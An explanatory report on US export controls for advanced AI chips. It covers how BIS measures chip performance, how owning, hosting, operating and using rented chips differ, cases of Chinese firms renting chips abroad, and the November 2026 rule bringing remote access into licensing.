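# Restricting Remote Access to AI Chips in the Same Way as Physical Possession

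## What US chip controls cover and how computing power is rented

US export controls on artificial intelligence (AI) chips require companies to get a government licence before sending the most powerful AI processors to certain countries or buyers, above all China and Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, introduced the controls in October 2022 to hold back China's military modernisation. A company can also use a chip without receiving it, by renting time on it over the internet from the data centre's operator. For years the controls left Chinese companies largely free to rent the same chips they could not buy, as long as the chips were outside China. Congress has considered bills on such rentals since 2024, and in November 2026 BIS brought some of them into its licensing system.

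### Chips, servers and data centres

An AI chip is a processor that performs many multiplications and additions at once. These operations make up most of the work of training a model, which means adjusting the billions of numbers inside it until its output improves, and of running the finished model, which is called inference. Nvidia, the American company whose products dominate the debate, sells its AI chips as graphics processing units (GPUs), a name that comes from their original use in video-game hardware. Its H100, introduced in 2022, is still a common unit of comparison, although newer chips outperform it. NVIDIA (2024) lists 80 gigabytes of memory for the H100 and a maximum power draw of 700 watts for its faster version.

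A large model needs more computing power than one chip can provide. Manufacturers therefore mount four or eight H100s in a server, a computer built to run unattended for users elsewhere, and link them so that they can pass data to one another at up to 900 gigabytes a second. Servers stand in racks, tall metal cabinets with shared power and network connections. Racks stand in rows in a data centre, a building that supplies electricity, cooling and a connection to outside networks. Eight H100s can draw 5.6 kilowatts, not counting the server's fans and other processors, so a few thousand of them need an industrial power supply. Developers build data centres where they can get power, land and permits, but the people who use the chips can be almost anywhere.

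The owner of a server does not have to own the building that houses it. Some companies only host, supplying space, power and cooling for servers that belong to someone else. The industry calls this colocation. The operator is the company that runs the servers and decides who may use them. One firm may be the owner, host and operator, or three firms in three countries may split these roles.

### What a customer rents

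Cloud computing is the business of renting out computers over the internet. Providers sell it at three levels, which differ in how much of the software they supply.

At the lowest level, Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS), the customer gets little more than raw computing power. A start-up might rent a thousand H100s for three months, install its own programs on them and train a language model from scratch. It can then copy the model's weights, a file of numbers, to its own machines before the rental ends. Platform as a Service adds the operating system and ready-made tools. An insurer might upload its claims letters to such a platform and have the provider's software adapt an existing model to them, without choosing the chips. With Software as a Service, the customer gets a finished application, such as a chatbot in a web browser. The chatbot's user also uses advanced chips, but only to get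 the application's answers.

The levels are not sharply divided. For example, a developer who pays to send questions to someone else's model from his own program falls between the second and third. The lowest level matters most for export control because it lets the customer do nearly anything the hardware permits, including training a new model.

Such rentals can be large. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, cites a $1.2 billion deal from December 2025 that gave the Chinese internet company Tencent access, through a Japanese cloud provider, to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, which are newer and faster than the H100. Tan also says that much of the new computing power in Southeast Asia will go to Chinese customers who have reserved it for five to seven years.

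### How the export rules work

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which apply to most commercial goods, software and technology and to some military items. Many of the items BIS controls are "dual-use", meaning they have both commercial uses and uses in weapons or weapons proliferation, according to BIS guidance reproduced by Kansas State University. AI chips are dual-use because the same processor can train a shopping assistant or a system that selects military targets.

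American goods remain subject to the EAR after they leave the country. Foreign-made goods can also be subject to it if they contain more than a set share of controlled American content or are the direct product of American technology. The direct-product rules matter for chips such as the H100, which Nvidia designs and TSMC makes in Taiwan, because a chip can need a US licence under them even if it has never entered the United States.

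Three kinds of transaction can require a licence. An export, under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, is chiefly an actual shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States. The term also covers the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, called a "deemed export". A reexport, under BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport*, is chiefly a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another. Goods that pass through a country in transit count as going to their final destination, so a server sent to China through Singapore is an export to China. An in-country transfer, under BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)*, is a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country, such as when a data centre company in Malaysia sells its servers to another firm there.

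BIS's *Part 732*, the EAR's guide to its own rules, lists five facts that determine whether a transaction needs a licence: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does, such as financing a weapons project. Chips face three sorts of control based on these facts.

Destination controls depend on the country receiving the goods. BIS publishes a chart of countries and reasons for control, and an X in the relevant cell means that the exporter needs a licence or must qualify for a listed exception, whoever the buyer is. End-user controls depend on who the recipient is, wherever it receives the goods. The most relevant example here is the headquarters rule, which since November 2023 has required a licence for advanced chips going to a company headquartered in China, or to its subsidiaries, even when the company taking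 delivery is elsewhere. End-use controls depend on the purpose. A component that needs no licence for an office computer may need one if the exporter knows that it will go into a supercomputer in China.

These differences affect how much an exporter has to find out. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains that a company can violate the item-based controls without knowing it, while many of the end-use and end-user controls apply only to those with "knowledge". Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes having reason to know something or being aware that it is highly probable, so avoiding questions does little to protect an exporter.

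An exporter that needs a licence applies to BIS, which reviews the application under a policy set in advance. The applicant can expect a refusal under a presumption of denial and a licence under a presumption of approval, while case-by-case review has no default outcome. A licence requirement is therefore not a ban, though it can come close to one under a presumption of denial.

Much of what follows concerns Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, among them China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), China includes Hong Kong in this context. It does not include Macau, so the chip rules name Macau separately each time. The destination-based requirement for advanced chips also covers countries that BIS lists for other security or missile-related reasons and, since November 2026,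 Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

### Which chips count, and how BIS measures them

BIS lists sensitive items in the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code. Entry 3A090 covers advanced chips, and its paragraph 3A090.a covers the most powerful ones. Entry 4A090 covers computers, circuit assemblies and components that contain chips above the 3A090.a limit, so nobody can avoid the control by shipping a complete server instead of loose processors. Other entries, ending in ".z", cover products that are classified elsewhere in the list, for example as encryption equipment, but perform at the same level.

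The main measure in 3A090 is total processing performance, or TPP:

**TPP = peak trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation**

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. AI work can use short, imprecise numbers, which a chip can process faster than long ones. Without bit length as a factor, a manufacturer's speed figure would depend heavily on which precision it chose to advertise. One multiplication followed by one addition counts as two operations, as it usually does on manufacturers' datasheets.

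For the faster version of the H100, NVIDIA gives a speed of 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That figure assumes "sparsity", a technique in which the chip skips numbers that developers have set to zero. The EAR count performance without it, which halves the speed to 1,979 trillion. The calculation is then:

**1,979 × 8 = 15,832**

The same chip handles 16-bit numbers at half the speed, about 989.5 trillion operations per second, which again gives 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. At 64 bits, the precision that much scientific computing needs, it performs 67 trillion, which gives 4,288. The highest result counts. A chip's name is not quite enough to classify it, because versions of the same chip can differ. A slower H100 that fits into a standard expansion slot performs 1,513 trillion 8-bit operations per second without sparsity, so its TPP is 12,104.

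Both versions of the H100 are far above the control threshold. Since the October 2023 revision, 3A090.a has covered chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and the faster H100 has more than three times that. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their TPP per square millimetre of silicon is high enough. This density test stops manufacturers from avoiding the controls by splitting one chip into several small ones.

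In the licensing instructions that CustomsMobile reproduces, aggregate TPP is the sum of the individual chips' values, so a server with eight of the faster H100s has an aggregate TPP of 126,656. The sum measures theoretical capacity and is a poor guide to how well the chips work together. It also leaves out memory, which often limits a chip's real speed on large models. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the faster H100 but more memory and quicker access to it. When BIS changed its policy for chips of that class in January 2026, it set a ceiling on memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can read its memory) as well as on TPP.

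### From October 2022 to November 2026

The present system began with BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), released on 7 October, which created entries 3A090 and 4A090. In October 2023, BIS (2023) simplified the thresholds, extended the licence requirement to more countries and added the headquarters rule. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for close allies, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. In January 2026, BIS moved applications to export H200-class chips from the United States to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions (Federal Register, 2026). BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and introduced a licence requirement for chips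 bound for data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau. It uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "Artificial Intelligence" because an executive order changed the term, but it refers to the same chips.

### The gap and the proposal

US chip controls apply to hardware, and they require a licence when a chip crosses a border or passes to a new user or a new use. But a customer can use a chip over a network without taking delivery of it.

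According to Tan, supporters of tighter rules find it inconsistent to restrict the sale of a chip while letting the same buyer use its computing power remotely. In its full form, their proposal would require a licence for remote access wherever receiving the same chips would require one.

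## Owning, hosting, operating and using a chip

The headquarters rule depends on who receives a chip. That can be hard to determine in the rental business, because contracts can have four different firms own, host, operate and use the same chip.

The owner holds legal title to the chip and can sell it, borrow against it or, once a rental ends, rent it to somebody else. The host has physical custody, which means the hardware sits on premises it controls. It can cut a server's power or let someone remove the server, even if it has no right to. The operator administers the servers. It installs the basic software, opens accounts, assigns machines to customers and locks out those who stop paying. The user runs its own programs on the chip and keeps the results. It needs an account and a network connection, and may not know which building the chip is in.

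A company owns, hosts, operates and uses its chips if it buys servers, installs them in its own building and trains its own models on them. An ordinary delivery usually leads to nearly the same arrangement. In August 2026, for example, Tencent and ByteDance, the Chinese creator of TikTok, had each recently received about 10,000 Nvidia H200s, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026).

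### What "possession" leaves unclear

In everyday speech, "possession" can mean legal ownership or physical custody, and people sometimes extend it to mean control over what a machine does. The difference rarely matters for a laptop, but it can determine who needs a licence when servers are rented.

*Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025) describes a fund that buys AI servers to lease them out. Adam Ooi, a director at a Malaysian family office, invested $5 million in it in January 2025. The fund's manager first found customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia, then bought hundreds of Nvidia servers for a data centre in Malaysia. The fund owns the servers and the data centre houses them, so either could be said to possess them. The customers in China neither own nor house the servers, although the manager bought them with those customers' business in mind.

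A user can also be in the same country as the chips. Huang and Lin's headline refers to Chinese developers who flew abroad with suitcases of hard drives. A developer who carries data to Malaysia and starts a training run there is using the chips in the same sense as one who logs in from Beijing.

Operation and use can also overlap. An Infrastructure as a Service customer may control everything that runs on a server for months. The provider is still the operator in the sense used here, because it decides whether the customer gets the server and it can take the server back.

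A host can learn little about who owns, operates or uses a chip just by having custody of it, so it has to ask. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* warns that US export controls also concern companies that only host their tenants' servers, though these companies may have assumed otherwise. The law firm explains that the EAR apply to the hardware for as long as it exists, and that a host may be liable for restricted chips or sanctioned users that come in through a tenant or sub-tenant. It advises hosts to ask tenants how the chips are classified, which licence or exception covers them, and who owns and uses them, and to reserve the right to audit the tenant and end the lease.

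### Five arrangements

The table applies the four relations to five ways a Chinese company can use advanced chips outside China. The last column gives the legal position before the November 2026 rule, assuming that the company does no military work and is not on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive specified American goods.

| Arrangement | Title | Custody | Operation | Use | Lawful before November 2026? |
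|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese firm's overseas subsidiary owns racks in a foreign company's building | Chinese subsidiary | Foreign host | Chinese subsidiary | Chinese group | Only with a licence |
| Foreign company buys chips for one Chinese tenant | Foreign company | Foreign company or its host | Foreign company | Chinese tenant | Generally yes |
| Large cloud abroad serves many customers, one of them Chinese | Cloud provider | Cloud provider or its host | Cloud provider | Chinese customer, for its share | Yes |
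| Reseller stands between cloud and user | Cloud provider | Cloud provider or its host | Cloud provider, with the reseller admitting users | Reseller's Chinese customer | Generally yes |
| Chinese firm rents from a data centre inside the United States | US provider | US provider or its host | US provider | Chinese firm | Yes |

These divisions are typical, but contracts vary. For instance, a cloud company may lease its servers from a bank, in which case the bank legally owns them.

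### Chinese-owned racks in a foreign building

Suppose the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese internet company buys a hundred racks of servers and puts them in a Malaysian company's colocation hall. The subsidiary's engineers run the servers, and the parent company's researchers train models on them.

This arrangement needed a licence before November 2026, because the headquarters rule treats the subsidiary like its parent. But for a year, many in the industry doubted that the requirement still applied. According to The Jakarta Post's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (2026), the Commerce Department created this uncertainty in May 2025 by announcing that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* explains that the rule had moved the headquarters requirement to a different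 part of the EAR. BIS confirmed only at the end of May 2026 that the requirement remained in effect. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* adds that the new guidance did not require data centres to stop using or servicing chips they already had, and that nobody could say how many chips had been shipped in the meantime.

Suppose the Malaysian company buys the same hundred racks, runs them itself and rents all of them to the Chinese parent. The parent's researchers can do the same training on the same machines, but before November 2026 the parent's involvement generally did not trigger a licence requirement. Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips*, which draws on Financial Times reporting, says this applied only if a compliant third party owned and managed the hardware. The law therefore depended on who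 owned and operated the chips, and largely did not restrict who used them.

### Chips bought for one Chinese tenant

The best-documented case of this kind is in Indonesia. The Wall Street Journal traced it in November 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* recounts it. Nvidia sold chips from its Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, to Aivres, a server maker in California. Aivres sold 32 server racks to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecommunications company, for about $100 million. Each rack held 72 chips, for a total of 2,304, so the price was roughly $43,000 per chip, including the rest of the rack.

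Aivres introduced Indosat to INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health, and Indosat went ahead with the purchase after INF signed a contract. By October 2025 the racks were at Indosat's site in Jakarta. Indosat owned, hosted and operated the chips, and INF had the use of them. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, stressed that INF never gets physical access to the chips, according to Fudzilla's *China taps Nvidia kit through a maze of middlemen*. That addresses concerns about custody, such as the chips ending up in Shanghai, but INF did not need physical access to train a model.

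Lawyers considered the deal legal because neither company was on the Entity List. But the headquarters rule, as Hogan Lovells summarizes it, covers chips "destined to or for" a company headquartered in China, and Indosat arguably bought its racks for INF. BIS took a position on such cases in the November 2026 rule, and Morrison Foerster calls the agency's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments "significant but contestable".

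The companies' Chinese connections don't change who owned the racks. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* reports that Inspur, a Chinese company, owns a third of Aivres' parent. The US government blacklisted Inspur in 2023 over alleged work on military supercomputers. INF's founder, Qi Yuan, is an American citizen who also heads the AI institute at Fudan University in Shanghai. According to Tom's Hardware, people from the university reportedly took part in the negotiations, although only INF signed. INF says it does no military research. If INF gave a Fudan researcher an account, that researcher would also be using the chips, and Indosat might know only INF's name.

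Both companies have had plans to grow. INF wanted to work with local data centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Fudzilla. In August 2026 Indosat launched Zankore, an AI infrastructure business with a target of 1 gigawatt of capacity, according to its sponsored article in The Jakarta Post, *Indosat launches Zankore by Indosat to serve Asia-Pacific’s AI demand* (2026). The November 2026 rule gives data centres that already supply significant computing power to Chinese companies 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

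ByteDance's plan with the cloud company Aolani, for about 36,000 chips in Malaysia, follows the same pattern at nearly sixteen times the size of the INF deal. The companies intended to install that many chips, so the total should not count as computing power that ByteDance already had.

### Tencent and Datasection

Datasection, the Japanese provider in Tencent's deal for 15,000 B200 chips, moved from marketing services into AI infrastructure in 2024. It said the chips were for Osaka and Sydney, and described the customer only as one of the world's largest cloud providers. Barron's identified the customer as Tencent in December 2025, according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China’s Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*. The Financial Times reported that the contracts were worth $1.2 billion, according to Wccftech's *China Tencent gains access to Nvidia Blackwell AI chips*.

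Benzinga (2025), also citing the Financial Times, reports that Datasection owns the B200 chips and operates the data centre near Osaka that houses them. Datasection therefore owned and operated the chips, and apparently hosted them too, while Tencent used them. The OECD's monitoring entry *Tencent Circumvents US Export Controls to Access Nvidia Blackwell AI Chips* (2025) notes that the arrangement did not violate the rules then in force. Nvidia said that the rules "by design" allowed approved firms to build such clouds outside controlled countries.

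A customer can pay more to rent chips than they cost to buy, and still not own them. According to an article republished by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, Datasection agreed in July 2025 to buy 5,000 B200s for Osaka for $272 million, supported by a three-year contract worth $406 million. Per chip, that is $54,400 to buy and $81,200 to rent for three years, or about one and a half times the purchase price. The rent also has to cover electricity, staff and the building, so the difference is not all profit.

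Datasection still benefits from owning the chips. Tencent has reserved most of the first 15,000 for three years, with options to extend. If a new rule forced Tencent out, it could not take the chips with it, and Datasection could rent them to someone else. But Datasection also bears the risk that the chips will have lost most of their value by the time the contract ends.

DataSection has kept expanding. In 2026 it began receiving servers with the newer B300 chip at a site in Japan, according to Telecompaper's *DataSection deploys Nvidia B300 GPU servers to Japan's first AI data centre*. It also plans to install 4,696 B200s near Bangkok for a single customer based in the United States, according to Telecompaper's *DataSection to deploy 4,696 Nvidia B200 GPUs at Thailand AI data centre*. The Bangkok plan divides the work between provider and customer much as the Osaka one does, but it differs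 for export control because of where the customer has its headquarters.

### Large clouds with Chinese customers

A large cloud provider buys chips for a pool that serves many customers. A Chinese start-up might rent 64 of them for a week, after which the provider assigns them to a bank in Sydney. When the chips left the factory, nobody could have known that the start-up would use them. Such a rental was lawful before November 2026, as Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) confirms.

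The biggest contracts look different from this. In October 2026 Tencent agreed to lease about 100,000 advanced chips in Southeast Asia for five years from Oracle, the American software and cloud company. The deal is worth $7 billion, with an estimated 30%, or $2.1 billion, due in advance, according to ChinaTechNews' *Tencent Secures $7 Billion Oracle Cloud Deal to Access AI Chips* (2026). Oracle serves many other customers, but a tenant that reserves so many chips for five years and prepays so much has much the same role as Tencent has at Datasection. This one contract covers about ten times the number of H200s reportedly delivered to Tencent that summer.

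ByteDance was an even larger customer, and Oracle's largest according to SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm. SemiAnalysis roughly projected that the two companies' biggest joint cluster, also in Southeast Asia, would reach the equivalent of perhaps 250,000 B300 chips by the summer of 2026. Oracle is the operator in both cases, but who holds title depends on how it financed the servers, and who has custody depends on whose buildings it uses. Under the November 2026 rule, continuing to serve either customer on this scale requires a licence.

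ByteDance and Alibaba also rent from smaller operators in Singapore and Malaysia. Some of those operators told the Financial Times, according to Tom's Hardware, that Chinese demand had grown since April 2025, when the US tightened restrictions on the weaker chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The two companies can train a model abroad and then run it in China on domestic chips. But private data may not leave China, so any further training on Chinese users' data has to happen there.

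### A reseller between cloud and user

A reseller rents computing power in bulk from a cloud provider and rents it out in smaller amounts or under its own name. The cloud provider still owns and runs the machines, but the reseller, which may own no hardware, takes over part of the operator's job by opening accounts and collecting payment.

The Datasection case may be an example. Techdatorom's *Tencent gains access to Nvidia Blackwell chips via offshore rental arrangement* (2025) reports that there was an intermediary between Datasection and Tencent. Techdatorom is an obscure site, so this detail is less reliable than the number of chips or the value of the contracts. If the report is right, Datasection's direct customer was the intermediary.

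Renting chips through a reseller was lawful before November 2026, as was renting them directly. But resellers make any rule about users harder to apply. Suppose a Japanese reseller rents 2,000 chips from a cloud provider and sublets 1,500 of them to a company in Shenzhen. The provider sends its invoices to Tokyo, and its records may show no link to China. BIS evidently had such arrangements in mind, because the November 2026 rule covers "direct or indirect access". The provider can apply the rule to indirect access only if it knows, or has reason to know, who the reseller's customers are.

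### Renting inside the United States

A Chinese company can also rent chips in the United States, for example in Virginia. An American provider then owns and operates the chips, and either it or an American host has custody of them. In May 2026, Tan described this arrangement as legal. Selling chips to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even if that company has a foreign parent, so BIS has few ways to put conditions on how the chips are later used.

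Little is publicly known about how much Chinese companies rent this way. Tan thinks some probably do, but that most prefer to rent in other countries because the US government is better able to collect intelligence at home. The US government has more legal power over the owner, host and operator in this arrangement than in any of the others, yet its chip controls have the least effect here.

### Which relation should a rule attach to?

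Ownership is easier to check than hosting, operation or use, because purchase contracts and company registers record it, but it is also easy to shift to another company. A Chinese company barred from owning racks in Malaysia can ask a Malaysian company to buy them and rent them out to it under a three-year contract that repays the purchase price. A rule based on ownership alone therefore mostly changes which company buys the chips, though it does keep Chinese companies from building up a stock that they could later move or sell.

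Physical custody matters for smuggling because a chip in the wrong warehouse may be in Shenzhen a week later. Inspectors can check custody by visiting a building and counting its servers. But a renter in China uses chips remotely and never has custody of them, so tighter control of warehouses would not affect its access.

The security argument is about who uses the chips. If the fear is that a Chinese company will train a model with military value, it matters little who owns the chips used for training. The INF and Tencent cases support this view, because in both the foreign owner bought hardware to meet a particular Chinese customer's demand. But outsiders cannot see how chips are used, and the user is often beyond the reach of American courts.

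The operator is in a better position to act. It knows who pays, decides who gets an account and can end access within minutes. The US government also has leverage over the operator that it does not have over a start-up in Shanghai, because the operator will need to buy more American chips. But a licence rule based on the operator's identity would not address the reason for restricting chips, which is the risk of misuse by customers, not by operators such as Indosat or Datasection.

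A sensible rule would base the licence requirement on the user's identity and make the operator responsible for obtaining the licence. The November 2026 rule comes close to this, because its requirement depends on who gets the computing power. If a data centre takes on a customer whose use requires a licence after the chips have arrived, BIS requires "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer" to obtain one. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to a company that had no part in the original sale.

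BIS could be clearer about which of these parties has to act first. The investors in the Malaysian server fund have an interest in the hardware but are unlikely to know who logs in, and they could do little more than require the operator to check. A reseller should count as an operator for the accounts it opens, because otherwise the cloud provider would learn only the reseller's name.

A rule based on use also has to define which users it covers. INF Tech is easy to classify because it has an office in Shanghai, but a company with a Singapore office, Chinese founders and a Cayman Islands holding company is harder.

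## When a company abroad counts as Chinese

The headquarters rule applies to any company "headquartered in, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in" Macau or a country in Group D:5. The ultimate parent is the company at the top of the ownership chain. If a Shenzhen company owns a Malaysian company that owns a Singapore company, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to the Singapore company, even if that company has never done business in China.

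The rule applies everywhere except the United States, because shipments into the country are neither exports nor reexports, according to BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for “Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items”* (2023).

Under the 2023 version, the supplier had little chance of getting the licence. Fenwick's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules* explains that in countries BIS had listed for other security reasons, a local company's application had a presumption of approval, while a Chinese subsidiary's had a presumption of denial.

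### Why BIS wrote the rule

In October 2023 BIS cited "credible open source reporting" that Chinese companies were using foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips, and were also accessing and operating data centres outside China. From 17 November 2023 it required a licence for deliveries to the subsidiaries, but it only asked cloud providers and others to comment on possible further rules on remote access, including a duty to check who their customers were. It did not require a licence for any remote access until three years later.

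BIS also applied the headquarters wording to weaker chips. A licence exception let companies export some of these to China if they notified BIS first and it raised no objection within 25 days. According to the 2023 FAQs, exporters had to give the same notice before supplying a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere else, such as a Beijing company's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur.

### How the rule seemed to lapse

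BIS first placed the rule in § 744.23 of the EAR, among the controls that depend on end use and end user. An exporter needed a licence if it had "knowledge" that the chips were destined for a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 changed this for the most powerful chips, those in paragraph .a of entries 3A090 and 4A090. It moved their licence requirement to § 742.6, where it became part of a worldwide requirement. If every foreign buyer needs a licence, a separate provision for Chinese subsidiaries is unnecessary. The requirement for the weaker chips in paragraph .b stayed in § 744.23.

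Four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. A server maker that wanted to sell B200s to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia in August 2025 would have found that the headquarters requirement in § 744.23 covered only weaker chips, and that BIS had promised not to enforce the worldwide requirement in § 742.6. Malaysia had not been among the countries to which such exports needed a licence before the Diffusion Rule, so the server maker might well have concluded that it could ship.

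The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, added to the confusion on 12 May 2026 by deciding that the non-enforcement policy was itself a "rule". Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) explain in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that the policy therefore could not formally take effect until BIS had submitted it to Congress and the head of the GAO. The two lawyers expected the decision to have little practical effect, because the GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything.

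A paper about the loophole then circulated in Washington, according to Michael West Media's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip sales to Chinese firms* (2026). BIS published its response on Sunday 31 May.

People still disagree about whether sales in the intervening year were lawful. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the State Department under President Biden, said "all of this was legal" (Al Jazeera, *US says ban on AI chip shipments applies to Chinese firms*). A BIS spokesperson told reporters that the requirements had been in place since 2023 (Quartz, 2026).

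BIS has the stronger argument about the text. § 742.6 required a licence throughout, and an agency's announcement that it will not enforce a regulation does not repeal it. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* makes the related point that the policy changed none of the licence requirements from before 2025. But a company that relied on the agency's announcement would have a sympathetic case, and BIS did not correct the misunderstanding for a year.

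### How many chips went through the gap

The public evidence is limited. Quartz, citing Reuters, reports that a source in the chip supply chain put the figure in the hundreds of thousands. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* (2026) gives the same range and attributes it to one South China Morning Post source. Both accounts may rely on the same unnamed person.

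The figure of 200,000 chips is large but not absurd. At the price Indosat paid, about $43,000 per chip including the rest of the rack, they would have cost roughly $8.6 billion. Tencent's later contract with Oracle covers about 100,000 chips, so Chinese demand on this scale exists. Tom's Hardware suggests that the gap could help explain a 366% rise in AI chip shipments to Malaysia. However, foreign-owned clouds buying chips to rent to Chinese customers would have produced the same rise without relying on the gap.

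McGuire thought that Chinese companies had bought chips "very likely at scale", but he said the number of shipments remained to be seen. He took the guidance's provision for data centres that already had such chips as an acknowledgement that sales had taken place. That inference is reasonable, but the provision doesn't indicate how many sales there were.

Tencent and INF Tech both arranged to rent chips from foreign owners during the same year. Renting would have been less attractive if their lawyers had been confident that an overseas subsidiary could buy the hardware. But the companies may have had other reasons to rent, such as saving capital or getting space in a finished data centre, so the rentals make very large purchases by overseas subsidiaries only slightly less likely. The figure of "hundreds of thousands" is best treated as a rumour from someone in a position to know.

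### The guidance of May 2026

BIS reasoned in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the promise not to enforce the Diffusion Rule did not affect the headquarters requirement, because the requirement was older than the rule. The promise covered only sales to buyers without a headquarters or ultimate parent in Country Group D:5 or Macau. An exporter could keep selling to a Malaysian-owned company in Malaysia without a licence, but would need one to sell to a Chinese-owned company there.

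BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), dated 17 June, confirmed that the guidance applied to everything containing the most powerful chips, including products that BIS classifies elsewhere as encryption equipment. It therefore covered complete servers, which most buyers order, as well as loose chips.

Exporters ended up worse off than in 2023, although BIS presented this as a continuation of the old rule. The requirement for the most powerful chips stayed in § 742.6, where, as Hogan Lovells points out, liability is strict, so an exporter can violate it even if its customer has successfully hidden a Chinese parent. Under § 744.23, the exporter would have violated the rule only with "knowledge". BIS argued that the requirement predated the Diffusion Rule, but strict liability for violating it did not.

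The guidance also said that, "until further notice", "bona fide operators" of data centres who otherwise complied with the EAR did not have to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing their chips because of it. Without this concession, a data centre in Johor might have had to switch off thousands of servers that it had accepted believing the sale was lawful.

BIS did not define "bona fide operator". The law firm Baker McKenzie thinks the term could cover several types of business in a data centre. A company that runs the servers is the obvious candidate, but the landlord may also qualify, since storing chips is closer to a landlord's work than an operator's. It is less clear whether a Chinese company's subsidiary can be a bona fide operator of racks it bought without a licence. BIS also gave no end date and did not explain how an operator could show good faith.

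The concession does not help the exporter that made the original sale. BIS referred readers to its procedure for voluntary self-disclosure, in which a company reports its own violation. Greenberg Traurig reads this as a possible sign that BIS expected companies to review the year's sales and report any that had needed a licence.

### What the host of Chinese-owned racks risks

A colocation company can break US law by dealing with chips that it knows somebody exported unlawfully, even if it has never bought a chip. The duty to get an export licence falls on whoever ships the hardware, but General Prohibition Ten of the EAR also prohibits these later dealings, including by companies outside the United States.

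Suppose a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary puts a hundred racks of AI chips in a Malaysian host's building. If the supplier had no licence, the racks carry what Greenberg Traurig calls the "taint" of a violation, and using or transferring them later might be a new violation. The host's liability depends largely on what it knew. A host is at greater risk of liability if it saw a Shenzhen company at the top of the tenant's ownership chart and never asked for the licence, or if it noticed inconsistencies in the shipping papers and didn't follow up.

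The potential penalties are large compared with the rent a data centre landlord collects. Greenberg Traurig puts the maximum civil penalty for each violation at about $370,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. On a $100 million sale of servers, that is $200 million. Criminal penalties run to $1 million and, for individuals, 20 years in prison, although prosecutors usually reserve them for wilful or repeated evasion. BIS can also cut a company off from American goods by denying it export privileges or adding it to the Entity List. For a data centre business, this may be worse than the fine, because the company could no longer get new American chips and its other tenants might leave.

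The May 2026 concession reduces the risk for racks that were already in place, provided the host counts as a bona fide operator. It does not cover new racks. It also does not clearly allow the subsidiary to sell its existing racks to another Chinese-owned company in Malaysia. That sale would be an in-country transfer to a new end user and would normally need its own licence.

Hosts can partly protect themselves before the racks arrive. Greenberg Traurig suggests getting the export filing from the American exporter and written confirmation from each intermediary that it complied with the rules. It also recommends a lease clause that makes the remaining rent due immediately if the host ends the lease because the tenant broke US law. Without that clause, a host that ends the lease to comply with the law could lose its largest customer's rent.

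### Headquarters, parents and the 50% test

All of these obligations depend on the terms "headquartered" and "ultimate parent", which BIS has left largely to common sense. Its 2023 FAQs use both terms without defining them, and its 2026 guidance and FAQ don't define them either.

A company's headquarters ordinarily means the place from which senior managers run it, which is often not where it is registered. The rule works only if "headquarters" is read this way, because Tencent and Alibaba are run from China but have holding companies registered in the Cayman Islands. But the wording doesn't settle where a company is headquartered if its chief executive lives in Singapore, its engineers work in Hangzhou and its board meets by video.

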